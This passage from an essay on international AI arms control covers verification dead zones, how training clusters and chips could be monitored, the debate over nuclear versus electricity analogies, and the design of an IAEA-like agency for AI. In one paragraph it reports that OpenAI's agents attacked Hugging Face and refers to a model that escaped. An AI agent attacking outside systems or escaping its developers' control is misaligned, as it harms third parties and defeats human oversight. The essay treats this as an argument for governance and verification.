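| **Wide use** | Warships and aircraft: agreements that relied on spying or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, and space technology since 1970: talks but no agreement |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". They examined 24 military technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. Five fell in the dead zone, and the only agreement among those was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The pattern fits their theory, but five cases aren't many, and they record no attempt at an agreement for one of them, motor vehicles.

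Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union launched satellites and tested missiles with the same rockets from the same sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American analysts could easily tell them apart and Washington stopped demanding inspections. By contrast, satellite technology became harder to distinguish from weapons, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban on anti-satellite weapons, and three rounds of talks failed.

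Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. They argue that military and civilian systems will look alike from the outside, and that governments won't let rivals study code they use everywhere.

However, Vaynman and Volpe's prediction concerns the military uses of AI. A cap on training forbids any run above a certain size, so inspectors don't need to know whether the model is for a hospital or an army. The committee behind the Baruch Plan took the same approach to nuclear plants. The drawback is that civilian users lose the larger models too. Vaynman and Volpe also left components such as microprocessors out of their data, which therefore offer no direct evidence about limits on chips.

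### Clusters, models and research

Training clusters have the best prospects for verification. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places them between missile silos and biotechnology, because they are big industrial sites but one cluster may serve paying customers, scientists and intelligence agencies. An inspector might ask for records of chip use and network traffic to confirm that a run stayed below a limit, but those records could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. Inference-only chips might make permitted equipment visibly different from forbidden equipment, as silos did for missiles.

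Daley argues, more originally, that better monitoring can make agreement harder. An analyst with good AI tools can infer a laboratory's research schedule from a series of innocent reports. The monitored country therefore shares less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Politicians on the other side use the doubt to demand more access, and the fear of spying grows. He wants monitoring systems that reveal only the answer to the agreed question and let the monitored country check what they collected, but he admits that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile state.

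Governments also make a political decision about how much certainty verification must provide. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven, but seismologists had not set either number. Later that year the two countries signed a treaty that did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

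Finished models are clearly in the dead zone. A bank or an army could use the same file to find software flaws, and a foreign inspector who examined it closely enough to tell which use it was for would learn a good deal about how it works. For such technologies, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what countries do instead of what they have. Trump and Xi's reported understanding on military decisions is one such limit. But other countries can respond only after a violation, which would be too late if a model's first misuse were catastrophic.

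Research is even harder to restrain, because a new training method has no separate military version and checking what researchers are doing means reading a company's most valuable secrets. National laws and whistleblowers therefore look more promising than foreign inspectors. If the theory is right, a treaty should focus mainly on chips and clusters, but it will then become less effective as research improves.

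### Nuclear weapons or electricity?

Sam Altman has argued that AI needs an agency on the scale of the IAEA, and in 2019 Bill Gates compared AI to nuclear technology because both were promising and dangerous. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reply that AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses throughout the economy. They think the nuclear comparison exaggerates governments' ability to stop models from spreading and distracts them from pursuing prosperity. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) concluded that a ban on all military uses of AI was probably infeasible because the technology is so widely available.

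This objection is strong against plans to control who has existing models, but weaker against a limit on the largest training runs. Electricity is also a general-purpose technology, and governments license power stations without licensing the appliances that use it.

In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe also choose electricity as the better guide to AI's military effects. Jeffrey Ding has since argued that a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy than from inventing it first, according to Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*. Britain led in steam power, for example, but the United States and Germany later overtook it. If Ding is right, slowing frontier development would harm a country less than talk of a race implies, provided its businesses could keep adopting existing models. But if AI systems start to design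 their successors, which no steam engine could do, being first may matter much more than it did in Ding's cases.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity, cars and the internet in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They have since explained in their newsletter of the same name that they didn't mean "normal" to trivialise the adjustment, and that the ideal title would have been "AI as Technology". Their latest reply on safety answers Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. By their account, Derek Thompson accepts their view of the labour market but thinks AI's dangers are unusual enough to justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling some products.

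Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and that AI has no such bottleneck. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a government trying to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would have to restrict those models, then license releases, then perhaps control where researchers travel. They would rather make society resilient, for example by helping hospitals fix their software and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They note that automated tools have long found software flaws far faster than people can, and that defenders benefited from them too.

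They are right that a chip shortage won't stop others from catching up with an existing model, but it does limit who can build a much better one, which is what capability restraint is about. Their argument also deals with misuse, where a restriction burdens a company for harm that someone else might do. Two months later, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, and no malicious customer was involved. Better defences would help against escaped agents as well, so resilience is worthwhile either way, but a developer would still have to decide whether to continue training the model that escaped.

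The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be roughly right about jobs in 2035 but thinks it matters more whether AI will change what it means to be human. Believing that AI could make a state much more powerful does not necessarily lead people to support limits on it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) start from that belief in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* and oppose limits.

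### An IAEA for AI

If the United States and China agreed to limit training runs and wanted an agency like the IAEA to check compliance, the IAEA's method would transfer well. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains that the IAEA compares a country's reports with what inspectors collect and with information from other sources, and draws a conclusion roughly once a year. A government that lies must therefore make its false report match evidence it doesn't control.

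| What the IAEA does | Would it work for AI? |
|---|---|
| Gathers public information in a database | Yes, and researchers could start without permission |
| Accepts voluntary reports beyond the legal minimum | Yes, if developers are willing |
| Requires itemised lists of nuclear material | Yes, for chips, if the agency can demand them |
| Watches sites with cameras and seals | Yes, for equipment, but not for what it computes |
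| Measures material and looks for a shortfall | Only for missing chips |
| Takes samples that can reveal past enrichment | No equivalent yet |
| Shares information in an emergency | Yes |

Krawec rates the database as highly feasible, voluntary reports as moderately feasible and hardware lists as least feasible. The lists rank lowest because no existing body could demand them. If a treaty created such a body, counting chips would be among the easier tasks.

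Inspectors can track uranium because it doesn't vanish, so whatever enters a plant must still be there or have left. A chip used for three weeks on a prohibited training run is still in its rack when inspectors arrive, and they will find nothing wrong unless something recorded what it computed. An agency inspecting AI development would need a trustworthy record of computation, which engineers have not yet perfected, and tests of what models can do.

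An agency monitoring AI would also have to work faster than one monitoring nuclear programmes. The 2015 Iran deal aimed to keep Iran about a year from a bomb. Brundage thinks some dangerous steps in AI might take months and others only hours or even seconds. He expects that an agency could track the ten largest data centres fairly easily but the top thousand only with great difficulty, and he doubts that it could always tell whether a company had switched off an important safety feature.

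Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose continuous monitoring of electricity, chip exports and cloud services, with unusual readings automatically triggering inspections. No government would then have to accuse another, the problem that has left the chemical weapons treaty's challenge inspections unused. But power use also changes for innocent reasons, so the members would have to agree in advance on how many false alarms to tolerate.

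AI inspectors would be expensive to hire. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Hiring a hundred such engineers at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year. That is little compared with the price of a large data centre, but governments may balk at paying inspectors more than their own leaders earn. The agency would also need to revise its methods every year or two, whereas the chemical inspectors' procedures from 1997 still largely work.

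The US and China might not want a neutral agency at first. In the 33 treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, states with a two-party agreement inspected each other 95% of the time. Under one such agreement, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years. These choices by governments don't show what worked best, but they suggest that a US-China deal would start with American and Chinese inspectors, and that a neutral agency would become more useful as other countries joined.

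Those other countries would want a way to challenge its findings. *Who Watches the Watchers?* examined 128 arms control agreements and found that inspectors' powers and members' burdens tend to grow together, while the right to contest a finding lags behind. Private companies would need that right too. The IAEA deals mainly with governments, but Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that AI laboratories can now alter global security faster than governments can write rules. The chemical inspectors regularly visit commercial plants, so they are a better model for dealing with companies.

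The IAEA reports violations to its members and the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions on Iran, but it can't punish anyone itself. When Israel was bombing Iran in June 2025, Brundage observed that nobody really doubted the agency's main findings. If an AI agency caught the United States or China breaking the limit, it would report to a Security Council where the accused country has a veto.
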